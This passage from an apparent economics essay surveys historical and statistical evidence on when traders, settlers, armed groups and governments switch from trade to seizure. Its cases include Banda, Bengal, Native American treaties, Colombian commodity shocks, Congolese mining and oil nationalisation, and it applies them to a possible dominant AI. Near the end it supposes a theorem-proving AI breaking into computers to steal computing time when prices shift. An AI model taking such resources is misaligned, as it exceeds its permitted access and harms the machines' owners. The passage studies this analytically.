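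The Dutch regarded these sales as breach of contract. The islanders could reply that a few leading men had no authority to bind everyone else, so the two sides disagreed about what each was entitled to. In 1609 a Dutch admiral landed soldiers to build a fort, and the islanders ambushed and killed him and several dozen of his men. The Dutch finished the fort but did not control the islands for another decade. During that time, English traders at the outer islands gave the Bandanese another buyer and a possible ally.

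In 1619 a treaty between the Dutch and the English required their rival companies to cooperate in Asia, so the islanders could no longer count on English help. That same year the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, captured Jakarta and made it a permanent base for ships and troops. In 1621 he arrived at Banda with roughly 2,000 men. They took the main island, executed 44 of the *orang kaya* and starved out many of the people who had fled to the hills. By the usual estimate, only about a thousand of the original inhabitants remained on the islands.

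The company then divided the nutmeg groves into 68 plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who had to sell their whole crop to the company at a price it set. Like Olson's stationary bandit, the company expected to stay for a long time. But unlike the bandit, it did not depend on its victims' work, because its future income came from the trees, which other workers could learn to tend.

The same company behaved differently in Japan. From 1641 the shogun's government confined its traders to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The Japanese had expelled the Portuguese two years earlier and could easily have done the same to the Dutch. The company accepted the restrictions and kept trading there until its collapse at the end of the eighteenth century. It was just as greedy in Nagasaki as at Banda, but it could not have conquered Japan with a force of 2,000 men.

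### The English East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company tried force in India long before force succeeded. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, partly to get better terms of trade. The emperor Aurangzeb's forces seized its trading posts and besieged Bombay. In 1690 the company begged for pardon, paid a fine of 150,000 rupees and went back to trading. The emperor could credibly threaten to punish the company because he needed its trade with India less than it did.

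After Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial rulers became largely independent of Delhi, and no single power could punish the company everywhere. From the 1740s the company fought its French rival in southern India. It raised regiments of Indian infantry for those wars and trained them in the European style, and it could later use them against Indian rulers.

In Bengal, the company's employees abused its exemption from customs duties by applying it to their private trade. They also strengthened the fortifications of Calcutta without the ruler's permission. The new ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the city in 1756. Robert Clive retook it in early 1757, then plotted with Bengali bankers and with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's own commanders. At Plassey that June, Clive had about 3,000 men against an army perhaps fifteen times as large, but much of that army stood aside, as Mir Jafar had arranged.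 Mir Jafar replaced Siraj ud-Daulah as ruler and paid large sums to the company and its officers.

In 1765, after another victory, the company made the Mughal emperor grant it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. In return, it promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. Clive expected the company to clear more than £1.6 million a year. It used some of the revenue to buy Bengali cloth that it had previously paid for with silver from Europe. A weaver might still receive money for his cloth, but the money now came from taxes on Bengal, so someone who looked only at the sale would not have seen that the company was paying with seized wealth.

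The men who fought at Plassey had different interests from the company. Its directors in London often warned against expensive wars, but a reply from them could take a year. Clive personally received £234,000 after the battle. Many of the company's servants hoped to make a fortune within a few years and go home, so they behaved more like Olson's roving bandits, even though they worked for an organisation that planned to stay.

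The company was slow to behave like a stationary bandit. By many estimates, a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal, yet Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. By 1772 it was so short of money that it needed a government loan, and Parliament began to regulate it the following year. The company did not fix the tax that Bengal's landlords owed it until 1793. Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might make a similar promise to encourage production. The company did much less to protect the peasants from the landlords.

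### Settlers and Native Americans

A merchant who wants cloth every year has a reason to keep the weaver alive and working, but a settler needs nothing more from a field's previous owner once he has the field. Even so, for several decades after independence, the United States bought much more land than it fought for. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) offers an economic explanation of why the country later turned to war.

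The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* summarises an article that models how settlers and Native Americans with conflicting claims each decided whether to press a claim or drop it. If both pressed, they could negotiate or fight. Until about 1830, treaties were frequent and battles rare. According to a newspaper summary cited in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, battles outnumbered treaties over the three decades after 1840, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased.

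Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army that grew out of the Mexican War of the 1840s and the Civil War. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. In a later book, Anderson estimated that the Mexican War led to almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War to about 25 more, according to a review by the historian Bradley Birzer (2017), *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*.

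Suppose that buying a valley would cost the government 40 units and raising troops to conquer it would cost 60, so the government buys. If it already pays a standing army, a campaign might add only 25 units, which makes conquest cheaper. Anderson added that full-time officers and military officials depended on wars for their careers and budgets. The American Conservative illustrates this with General Sherman's remark in 1866 that he did not see how "we can make a decent excuse for an Indian war", but a general who saw no good reason to fight one could have said the same.

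The early United States found war expensive. In 1791 Native American forces in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. The next year Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that a war over a few illegal settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He preferred to send troops against the settlers.

A small regular army did not always mean that force was scarce, however. Chris Bray argued in *When Numbers Make Bad History* (History News Network, 2008) that the early United States found soldiers wherever it needed them. It paid settler paramilitaries to raid villages, put state troops under federal command, and used Creek allies against the Seminoles. If the federal government was already paying for such raids, the regular army's growth after the 1840s changed the cost of fighting less than its size suggests.

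#### What a count of treaties leaves out

Some treaties were exchanges that one side could not refuse. In 1835 a minority of Cherokee signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the Southeast. Most Cherokee rejected it, but in 1838 the army forced them west, and thousands died. Because there was no battle, a count of treaties and battles would include the treaty but miss the forced removal.

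In California, more than a hundred native nations agreed in 18 treaties in 1851 to give up about 66 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost nearly all of this land without payment. Senator Weller of California explained that if anyone found gold on the reservations, the whole army could not keep miners out. The government had a commitment problem because it could not make its own citizens respect the agreement.

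Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied treaty terms and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for tribes' land. From 1790, federal law also forbade tribes to sell to anyone else, so they could not seek a better offer elsewhere. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses game theory to study the violence and coercion before land negotiations. By the weakness test, many treaties look like partial seizures even if no fighting took place.

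Treaties disappeared after the Civil War partly because the law changed. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native American nations, and the government afterwards acquired land by statute and presidential order. We can therefore learn little from a ratio of battles to treaties for the years after 1871.

#### Soldiers, settlers and railways

In *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022) tested the army's role in conflict with Native Americans against other explanations. They recorded whether each of six western military districts had a deadly conflict between the army and Native Americans in each month from 1869 to 1890. They found that neither the size of the army nor gold and silver discoveries had a significant effect. Immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of conflict by about 46 per cent.

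More settlers might move west because fighting has already cleared the land, so a correlation between immigration and conflict would not show which caused the other. The study therefore looked at immigration set off by recessions in Britain, because wars in the American West did not cause those recessions. The method works only if the recessions affected the fighting through immigration alone, but they could also have affected it through investment in American railways or the prices of American goods.

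The result does not refute Anderson and McChesney, because a standing army existed throughout the study period, 1869 to 1890. The study can therefore compare a larger army with a smaller one, but not a standing army with local militias. Del Angel and colleagues also describe how settlement made war cheaper. Before the Civil War, troops might abandon a campaign when supplies ran out, but later they could buy food and fodder from nearby settlers. Settlers had a reason to provoke fighting, since it brought government contracts.

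One war ended with the government withdrawing. In the 1860s the Sioux, Cheyenne and other nations attacked settlers who crossed their land on the Bozeman Trail, a route to the goldfields of Montana. The army sent troops but fought badly, and in 1868 it signed a treaty that recognised the tribes' control of the land. New railways had made the trail less useful, so the government gave up little by leaving. In the 1870s prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, inside the Sioux reservation, and by 1876 the army was at war with the Sioux again.

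Native Americans also chose between the economic and political means. Del Angel and colleagues report that the government failed to deliver food and ammunition promised to tribes on the southern Plains, and that several tribes then raided for provisions. The raids could be called theft or debt collection, depending on whether one counts the promised supplies as already belonging to the tribes.

Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a later version of his paper, lists Anderson and McChesney's article among studies showing that people can cooperate without a government to enforce their agreements. The early treaties support that reading, but cooperation was weakest when Native Americans most needed it, after the other side had become much stronger.

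### Fur traders and marsh farmers

In 1670, a royal charter granted the Hudson's Bay Company a vast territory in what is now Canada. The people who lived there had not agreed to this, and in practice they kept control of the land. For most of its first century, the company stayed in a few posts on the shore of Hudson Bay and waited for Cree, Assiniboine and other traders to bring furs.

Conquest would not have brought the Hudson's Bay Company many more furs. The company had at most a few hundred men around Hudson Bay, and trapping required skilled hunters who worked alone or in small groups across thousands of miles of forest, where overseers could not have guarded them. The company also relied on local hunters for much of its food. A hunter who disliked its prices could take his furs to the French instead, and the company generally paid more where French traders were close.

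The trade was sometimes violent. In the 1750s Cree men killed the staff of one inland post after a quarrel with its master, and the company hanged three people in response but did not go to war with the Cree. European traders fought each other more readily. The French repeatedly captured the company's posts, and in 1816 a battle between the company's men and allies of the rival North West Company left more than twenty dead.

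The two companies merged in 1821, so hunters across much of the region no longer had another large buyer. The merged company could pay them less, but it still needed them and did not try to enslave them. Their weaker bargaining position did not lead to conquest.

The merged company's managers treated beaver differently depending on how long they expected the company to stay. In areas they thought it would keep, they acted like stationary bandits and tried to limit trapping so that the animals could recover. They expected to lose the Snake River country, south of the Columbia, to the United States, so there they acted like roving bandits and sent trappers to strip the rivers of beaver. They did this partly so that American trappers would have no reason to come farther.

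In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company transferred its claim to the territory to Canada for £300,000 and a share of the farmland. Nobody bought the land from the people who lived on it. The company had held back from taking land largely because it wanted furs instead. Canada wanted the land for farms and railways, and from 1871 it made treaties that confined many of the inhabitants to reserves.

Settlers who farmed could also live peacefully beside native people. The Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy, were on good terms with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century. The Acadians built dykes to drain tidal marshes and farmed the drained land, so they took relatively little of the forest where the Mi'kmaq hunted. The two peoples also traded and intermarried. The peace ended when the British deported most of the Acadians, beginning in 1755.

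### Producers who kept little to steal

In west central Africa in the nineteenth century, armed middlemen travelled inland in caravans from near the coast to get ivory, beeswax and rubber for export. They were often stronger than the villages they visited, no government protected the villagers, and a caravan might never return. These are the caravans in Leeson's model, and they supplied cloth and other goods on credit because the villagers stored little that could be seized.

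In Leeson's account, producers also demanded tribute from the middlemen. He interprets it as compensation for risk, since some caravans still came to rob and tribute from the peaceful ones helped cover the losses.

For centuries, traders in the region had also bought captives for sale across the Atlantic. Keeping little rubber in store did not protect a village from slave raiders, because the raiders took people. Villagers had to hide, flee or fight.

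### Oppenheimer's raiders

Oppenheimer also thought that raiding depended on what people could store. He reported that grain spoiled so quickly in Central Africa that peasants turned the surplus into beer. By contrast, raiders can drive stolen cattle home and breed them.

In his account, herding also trained people to fight. A steady supply of milk and meat made herdsmen strong and allowed their numbers to grow, and riding made them mobile. Moving camp taught them discipline, and a well-ordered tribe could pack its tents within an hour. Their work left them free to rob in autumn, when the horses came back strong from the pasture. Peasants, by contrast, were tied to their fields and slow to assemble, and nobody worked those fields while they were away fighting.

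Oppenheimer explained the treatment of captives in a similar way. Hunters could not store meat and had no use for another person to feed, so they killed their prisoners or adopted them. Herdsmen had a reason to spare captives, because they could put them to work with the animals, but they kept them as slaves. Oppenheimer thought slavery began this way.

Oppenheimer divided the growth of the state into six stages, though he accepted that many states had skipped some. At first, raiders kill peasants, burn houses and drive off the herds. Later they realise that dead peasants cannot plough and felled fruit trees bear no fruit, so they take only the surplus and leave the peasants enough to live on until the next harvest. Next the peasants deliver the surplus as tribute, and the raiders settle nearby to guard them from other raiders. Finally the raiders judge the peasants' disputes and merge with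 them into one people. Oppenheimer compared the early raiders to a bear that destroys a beehive, and those who take only the surplus to a bee-keeper who leaves the bees honey for the winter. Olson drew a similar distinction between two kinds of bandit 85 years later.

Oppenheimer's raiders also traded. A herdsman who had captured more slaves than he could use needed a market where he could exchange them for salt, metal or cloth. He therefore protected markets, even in places he could have looted, and collected a toll. Vikings were even keener to trade, because ships made it easy to carry plunder to market. Oppenheimer also described merchant colonies that began under treaties in foreign harbours and later became centres of power. The English East India Company repeated this pattern at Calcutta.

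Several of Oppenheimer's examples do not fit his theory. He quoted the ethnologist Ernst Grosse, who noted that some of the most warlike peoples known, including those of Dahomey and Ashanti in West Africa, were farmers. Fishing peoples on the northwest coast of America kept slaves and had nobles, though they owned no herds. Oppenheimer explained that rich fishing grounds could support slaves as pastures could, and that these peoples raided less by sea because they had no wealthy neighbours within reach. In the Americas, which had no horses or cattle before Europeans came, he identified hunters rather than herdsmen as the conquerors of peasants.

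A smaller group could also rule a larger one. Among the Tuareg of the Sahara, one subject group could reportedly field ten times as many warriors as its masters. Oppenheimer nevertheless claimed that people prefer the political means wherever they have the power and the opportunity. The Dutch at Banda fit that claim well, but the Hudson's Bay Company after 1821 fits it poorly unless "opportunity" means that force would also have been profitable, which would make the claim nearly a truism.

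### The conditions that recur

The table sets out the company, settler and caravan cases.

| Traders | What they wanted | What restrained them | What changed before they turned to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch at Banda | Control of all nutmeg | English rivals and limited forces | Treaty with England and a new base |
| Dutch in Japan | Silver, copper and other goods | A government that could expel them | They did not turn |
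| English in Bengal | Cloth and trading privileges, later taxes | Mughal power | Mughal decline, a trained army and local allies |
| American settlers | Land | The expense of war | A standing army, railways and more settlers |
| Hudson's Bay Company | Furs | Dependence on scattered hunters | It did not turn |
| Caravans in west central Africa | Ivory, wax and rubber | Little in store to seize | Many traded once producers stopped keeping stocks |

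Shortly before all three conquests, force had come to require fewer resources or a power that might have punished its use had weakened. The goals of the Dutch and English companies changed much less. The English wanted better terms from Indian rulers in both 1686 and 1757, and they lost the first time. This supports the weight the models give to the return on force.

Whether traders turned to conquest also depended on what they wanted. Land and nutmeg groves stay in place and keep their value when their owners have gone, whereas furs came from skilled trappers who could disappear into the forest. Dependence on other people's work can also lead to slavery, as it did among Oppenheimer's herdsmen and the planters at Banda, but workers in a nutmeg grove are much easier to guard than trappers.

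A long time horizon restrained traders less reliably. It helps explain why the Hudson's Bay Company conserved beaver in some regions and stripped them from others. But the Dutch company destroyed Banda's society even though it planned to stay, since it could replace the people. The English company kept collecting revenue through a famine in Bengal. It could not replace the people there, but its officers would go home long before the damage reduced its revenue.

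### What famous conquests leave out

A list of famous conquests leaves out traders who never tried force and those who tried it and lost, so anyone relying on it would overestimate how often force succeeded. Few people have heard of the English company's defeat in 1690, for example, though Plassey is famous. Similarly, the year after the Dutch conquered Banda, a Dutch fleet attacked the Portuguese at Macau, on the coast of China, but the defenders inflicted heavy losses and drove it off.

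Leaving out the peaceful cases can also make a common event look like a cause. Suppose that 10 of 100 trading relationships ended in conquest, and that a rival buyer had withdrawn in 8 of those 10 and in 72 of the 90 that stayed peaceful. Conquest then followed in 8 of the 80 relationships with a withdrawal and 2 of the 20 without one. The rate is 10 per cent in both groups, so the withdrawals don't explain the conquests. Someone who studied only the 10 conquests would find a withdrawal before 8 of them and could mistake it for the cause.

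Looking for a change just before each conquest has the same weakness. Empires declined, armies grew and treaties shifted in most decades of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so a historian can nearly always find one. Comparisons within one organisation are more convincing because more of its character stays the same. For example, the Dutch company had the same directors in Japan and at Banda, and the English company in Mughal India lost one war and later won another.

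Oppenheimer's definition of the state also prevented his critics' peaceful examples from counting against him. When ethnologists showed him governments without classes, he replied that these were not states, because he defined a state as rule by a conquering class. Many of his own examples came from nineteenth-century geographers and travellers, who were more likely to write about people who raided caravans than about peaceful farmers.

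## Statistical studies of when armed groups and governments take

The Dutch company faced a much weaker opponent at Banda than in Japan, but the two places also differed in many other ways. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which the gain from taking changed while most other things stayed the same. Changes in world prices provide many such cases. When events abroad raise the price of oil, the gain from taking it rises in every district that produces it, although the people there did nothing to cause the change. Researchers can compare those districts with others in the same country, including peaceful ones that a list of famous conquests would leave out.

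Suppose armed groups attack a country's coffee towns 10 times a year and its other towns 10 times a year. The coffee price then collapses, and attacks rise to 15 a year in the coffee towns and 12 elsewhere. The increase of 2 elsewhere suggests how much attacks in the coffee towns would have risen anyway, so researchers attribute the other 3 attacks to the price collapse. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if attacks would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the price collapse.

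### Coffee and oil in Colombia

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) applied the method to Colombia's civil war between left-wing guerrillas, the government and right-wing paramilitaries. They counted attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005.

Dube and Vargas found that violence increased when coffee became cheaper and when oil became more expensive. The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, which they estimated led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more deaths in coffee municipalities, compared with other areas. The price of oil rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14 per cent more paramilitary attacks in oil municipalities.

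Dube and Vargas explained this with two effects. The first is the wage effect, in which better pay for honest work keeps people out of fighting. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so when the price fell, wages and working hours fell most in the coffee municipalities, and people there gave up less by joining an armed group. The second is the prize effect. Oil production employs few people but earns large sums for companies and local governments, so when the oil price rises, there is more to take and wages hardly change.

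Armed groups had several ways of taking the oil money. Paramilitaries drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it "the flute", and sold the stolen oil on the black market. According to Colombian press reports cited in an early draft of Dube and Vargas (2008), the mayors of six oil towns let one paramilitary group control more than half of their towns' budgets. Elsewhere, paramilitaries forced officials to give public contracts to certain firms, then took 30 per cent of the money from those firms.

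#### A model of both effects

Dube and Vargas based their explanation on a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which each person chooses between working and raiding. Suppose a district has 100 people, who can each earn 1 unit a year by working, and oil wells that earn their owners another 100 units. Raiders produce nothing and take a share of all income, including the workers' wages. Their combined share is 2 per cent times the square root of their number, so 4 raiders take 4 per cent and 16 take 8 per cent.

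With 16 raiders, the 84 workers and the wells produce 184 units. The raiders take 14.7 units, or 0.92 each. Each worker keeps 92 per cent of 1 unit, which is also 0.92, so nobody gains by switching between working and raiding.

In general, if R is the number of raiders, s the share they take, N the number of people, P the wells' earnings and w the wage, people stop changing sides when

R/s = N + P/w

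The left side grows as more people turn to raiding. The number of raiders therefore depends on P/w, the ratio of the prize to the wage.

| Wage | Wells' earnings | Raiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 |
| 1 | 200 | 36 |
| 2 | 200 | 16 |

If the wage doubles, 7 of the 16 raiders go back to work. If the wells' earnings double instead, 20 workers become raiders. If both double, the district is twice as rich but has the same number of raiders.

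A single good can also have both effects. A higher price for coca, the plant used to make cocaine, raises farmers' incomes and gives armed groups more to fight over. *Cultivation and competition in Colombia* (Stoelinga, 2023) therefore measures farmers' income from coca separately from what criminal groups could earn from it.

#### Doubts about the Colombian estimates

Dube and Vargas checked satellite data and found no switch to coca in the coffee municipalities when coffee prices fell. Such a switch could also have explained the coffee result, by attracting armed groups to the drug money. They also considered whether local governments had invited paramilitaries to guard the oil, but that would not easily explain why massacres by paramilitaries increased too. The pattern extended to six other exports, with coal and gold resembling oil, and sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco resembling coffee.

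The size of the coffee effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2008 draft, the same fall in price led to only 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 8 per cent more clashes and 6 per cent more deaths. The estimate for paramilitary attacks in oil municipalities changed only from 13 to 14 per cent.

A more basic difficulty is that the method compares places with each other. If a guerrilla unit moved from a cattle district to a coffee district because recruits had become cheaper there, attacks would rise in the coffee district and fall in the cattle district. The comparison would show a large effect even if the country as a whole was no more violent.

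### Forty-six natural experiments

Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman, however, compared whole countries and found that price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts began. To see which results held up, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (2021), all of which used difference-in-differences to study how world prices affected armed conflict.

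On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but this average combined effects in opposite directions. When Blair and colleagues separated the goods, they found that higher prices for farm products reduced conflict. Higher prices for oil, and for minerals that people can dig by hand and easily loot, increased it.

The pooled results support Dube and Vargas's distinction well beyond Colombia, but they have limits. The experiments measured different outcomes, including whether a conflict started, whether one was under way and how many people died. The finding for farm products did not extend to the outbreak of the most severe conflicts. Hand-dug minerals also do not fit a simple contrast between goods that need many workers and goods that need few, because mining them takes a great deal of labour. For those minerals, how easily armed men can take the product seems to matter more.

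### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) compares two hand-dug minerals that differ in how easily miners can hide them. A miner in eastern Congo may dig 20 kilograms of coltan, an ore used in electronics, in a day. Porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group at a roadblock can see and tax it. A gold miner finds at most about 10 grams a day, which he can hide in his clothes or swallow.

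The prices of both minerals rose for reasons that had nothing to do with Congo. In 2000, coltan processors expected heavy demand for Sony's new games console, the PlayStation 2, and their buying drove the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place to put their money. Sánchez de la Sierra's team reconstructed what armed groups did each year from 1995 at 411 mines and in the 239 villages where the miners' families lived. On average, a mine was ten hours' walk from its village.

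The table shows how a doubling of the world price changed the chance of each event in a given year. The figures are estimates from the study's 2018 manuscript, converted into percentage points.

| Event | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the mine or village | Up 14 | No clear change |
| One armed group controls the mine | Up 5 | No clear change |
| An armed group taxes output leaving the mine | Up 4 | No clear change |
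| An armed group charges people to work at the mine | No clear change | Up 3 (weak evidence) |
| One armed group controls the village | No clear change | Up 8 |

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups first fought over the mines. The winners often stayed, taxed the coltan and protected the miners, much as Olson's stationary bandit would. The effect was strongest near airstrips, because the roads were poor and traders flew the coltan out.

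Gold miners could hide their gold from armed groups, but they still had to walk to work, and their families still had to buy food. The armed groups therefore settled in the villages where people spent the gold money. They sold work permits and taxed the food markets. As gold became more valuable, they set up offices to collect the taxes.

Some of these groups came to resemble governments. Sánchez de la Sierra described a militia that, in September 2017, had 2,377 members and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took censuses, issued mining permits and charged businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's. The AIs in Thompson's "market for theft" would have a similar reason to take less if people could leave them.

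#### Who gained from being taxed

Sánchez de la Sierra measured how well each village was doing by combining cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Villages scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher under local or regional militias than with no armed group in control, and about a third of a standard deviation higher under Congolese army units that were collecting illegal taxes for themselves. Villages under groups with foreign ties did no better than those with no group in control, although the groups with foreign ties also taxed regularly and kept tax offices in most years.

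Armed groups may have preferred villages that were about to prosper anyway. To check this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement, after which many groups left. The militias still appeared to have made villages better off, and there was still no reliable benefit from the foreign-linked groups. A stake in future taxes was therefore not enough to make a group help the people it taxed. Militia members often came from the villages themselves and may have cared more about what happened to their neighbours.

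The study relies largely on people's memories, in some cases of events almost twenty years earlier. The researchers trained local historians and checked their accounts in private interviews, but remembered prices were so unreliable that they used American prices instead. Some of the difference between coltan and gold may also reflect differences between the groups in control. The coltan boom came during a war, when militias and foreign-linked groups were in charge, while the price of gold rose mostly after the new national army had moved in.

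#### What happened when taxing became impossible

Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, in *On the Ends of the State*, tested whether armed groups in the region held back from plunder because they expected to keep collecting taxes. In 2009 a military operation drove rebels out of villages they had been taxing. The rebels could no longer tax the villagers but could still raid them, and they turned to violent plunder. Where the government negotiated instead, the rebels did not start plundering, but negotiating damaged the government's legitimacy.

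Olson predicted this behavior for a ruler who expects to lose power soon. The rebels' goals had not changed, but they could no longer expect income from the villages for as long. Revenge may account for some of the violence, if the rebels believed that villagers had helped the army. Either way, the operation removed the rebels' reason for restraint but left them able to attack.

### Grain, roots and the first states

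The crops farmers plant can also make their wealth easier or harder to take. A field of wheat or barley ripens all at once, and the dry grain keeps for months, so soon after the harvest a village has most of its food for the year in one place, where a tax collector can take it. Cassava roots can stay in the ground for a year or more, so farmers dig them up as needed, and the roots rot within days of harvest. An army living on cassava would have to keep digging it up and eat it on the spot.

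Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argued that this difference explains where states arose, because rulers needed a crop they could take. The older theory was that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus supported rulers. Mayshar and colleagues replied that better harvests alone would mostly have led to more people, who would have eaten the extra food.

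A replication of *The Origin of the State* divides the paper's argument into three claims. The first is that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, meaning more layers of rulers above the village. The second is that more productive land did not have a similar effect. The third is that societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm. This last claim is the hardest to explain under the older theory, because root crops can produce a lot of food.

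Mayshar and colleagues looked at how much food cereals could yield compared with tubers in each local climate, which no ruler could change. They did not simply compare societies that grew grain with those that grew roots, because rulers might have forced their subjects to plant grain in order to tax it. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar reported that hierarchy was more likely where cereals had the greater advantage. He called good land for roots and tubers "a curse of plenty", because it prevented states from forming and held back economic development.

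However, climate may have affected states in other ways. Places that suit wheat better than cassava tend to be drier and cooler, which may have reduced tropical disease and made it easier for armies to march. Neighbouring societies also copied each other's crops and governments, so hundreds of societies are not hundreds of independent tests. And not every root crop is hard to tax. People in the Andes freeze-dried potatoes to make them keep for years, and the Inca state stored them alongside maize.

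Whether the curse left farmers worse off depends on what the rulers did with the grain. Farmers who grew roots kept their harvests but may have gone without the roads and courts a state could provide.

### When governments seize oil fields

An oil company cannot hide or move an oil field. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies' property when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak.

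The researchers measured institutions in two ways, by the limits on a leader's power and by the level of democracy, according to their summary for VoxEU, an economics website. The results held for both measures. The same country was also more likely to seize oil property in periods when its institutions were weaker, which makes it less likely that the finding only reflects lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

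Nationalising an oil field can be wasteful even for the government that does it, because the foreign company often runs the field better. Guriev and colleagues explained such seizures as a commitment problem on both sides, since the government cannot credibly promise never to seize the field and the company cannot credibly promise to pay high taxes.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company earns 100 units a year from an oil field and pays half in tax. If the government seized the field, it would run it less efficiently and earn 80, but the seizure would also scare off other foreign investors, costing it 40 a year. That would leave it with 40, less than the 50 it gets in tax, so it does not seize the field.

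Now the oil price doubles. The company earns 200 and pays 100 in tax. If the government ran the field, it would earn 160 and keep 120 after losing the same 40 from other investors. That is more than the 100 it gets in tax, so it seizes the field, even though the field then earns less. Both sides would have preferred a tax of 130, which would leave the company with 70 instead of nothing. But once the threat of seizure had passed, the company could hide profits or lobby for lower taxes, so the government has no reason to trust the offer.

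The main weakness of the statistics is that every country faces the same world oil price. There have been only a few periods of very high prices, and the one in the 1970s came when many former colonies were asserting control over their resources and copying each other's policies. Oil-producing governments were also pushing up the price then, so nationalisation may have helped raise it. Comparing a country with its own past does not remove this weakness.

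Governments that nationalised oil often disputed that they were seizing anything, arguing that the oil belonged to the nation and that earlier rulers had given it away under colonial or corrupt contracts.

### What moved the takers

These studies suggest that four things influence when armed groups and governments take property: its value, how easily its owners can hide or move it, how much honest work pays, and who can punish or stop the taker.

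A resource's value alone does not reliably predict whether armed groups will try to take it. Coffee was one of Colombia's largest exports, yet a higher coffee price reduced violence in the coffee districts. Much of the coffee money went to large numbers of workers as wages, while oil money was concentrated in pipelines and town budgets, where a small armed group could seize it.

The ease of taking is more useful to forecasters because they can often judge it before anyone takes anything. Anyone who knew how much a day's output of coltan and of gold weighed could have guessed where armed groups would set up roadblocks, but it would have been harder to guess that they would respond to hidden gold by taxing the villages.

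The evidence on the effect of honest pay comes mainly from people whom armed groups could recruit, such as rural Colombians who could pick coffee instead of fighting. It is weaker evidence about commanders who are already rich or guerrilla leaders who want to overthrow the government.

The effect of outside restraint is the hardest to study, because countries with strong courts and elections differ from others in many other ways. The Congolese operation is a clearer test, and partial restraint there made the victims worse off.

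The same reasoning applies to the theorem-proving AI that could rent computers or break into them. If customers paid more for its software, it would gain more from working, as coffee pickers did when coffee prices were high. If computing time became more expensive, its earnings would buy less and a stolen machine would be worth more. Both effects would push the AI towards theft.

But all the price studies measure changes from an existing level of violence. When the oil price rose, Colombia already had thousands of armed men who could reach its pipelines. Norway's oil also became more valuable, but no paramilitaries appeared there.

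## Laboratory experiments in which people can produce, trade or steal

Experimenters can set how much people gain from taking, whereas statistical studies depend on outside events to change it, as when a new games console drove up the price of coltan. Experimenters can also start with people who have never fought each other. Volunteers typically sit at computers, where they earn real money by producing something on the screen and can also take what others have produced. Some experiments add ways to defend property, form groups or talk. Because experimenters set what every choice pays, they can work out what purely selfish people would do and compare it with what the participants did.

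### Fighting in pairs

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people to test the paradox of power, in which the poorer side fights harder and catches up. Pairs of participants, some meeting once and others repeatedly, played a version of the worked model of two armed sides.

According to the summary in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003), people produced less when the experimenters made fighting more decisive. Under some versions of the contest function, the two partners' incomes also ended up more equal than their endowments. Both results match the theory, but they cannot show how decisive fighting is in a real dispute, because the experimenters chose how decisive to make it.

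Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, made one person in each pair the defender and the other the attacker. The defender first divided their resources between producing and guarding. The attacker saw this choice, then divided their own resources between producing and raiding. Each pair met only once, so nobody could gain from a reputation for fairness or revenge.

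In theory, the attacker should not raid when attack is weak compared with defence. He should put all his resources into raiding when attack is more effective, and only part of them when it is more effective still, presumably because a very effective raider can take most of the goods with less effort. Participants' choices moved clearly towards these predictions over eight decision periods, mostly in the first few. People's behaviour when they first have a chance to steal may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour after some practice.

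### Seven robbers out of ten

Duffy and Kim studied larger groups, each with ten students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 30 rounds, every student chose whether to produce or rob, and producers also chose how to split their time between production and defence. The instructions called the two roles "Type A" and "Type B" and never mentioned robbery. Participants could not talk to each other.

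Everyone had a table of payoffs. This extract shows what one person could earn in a round if the other nine all produced.

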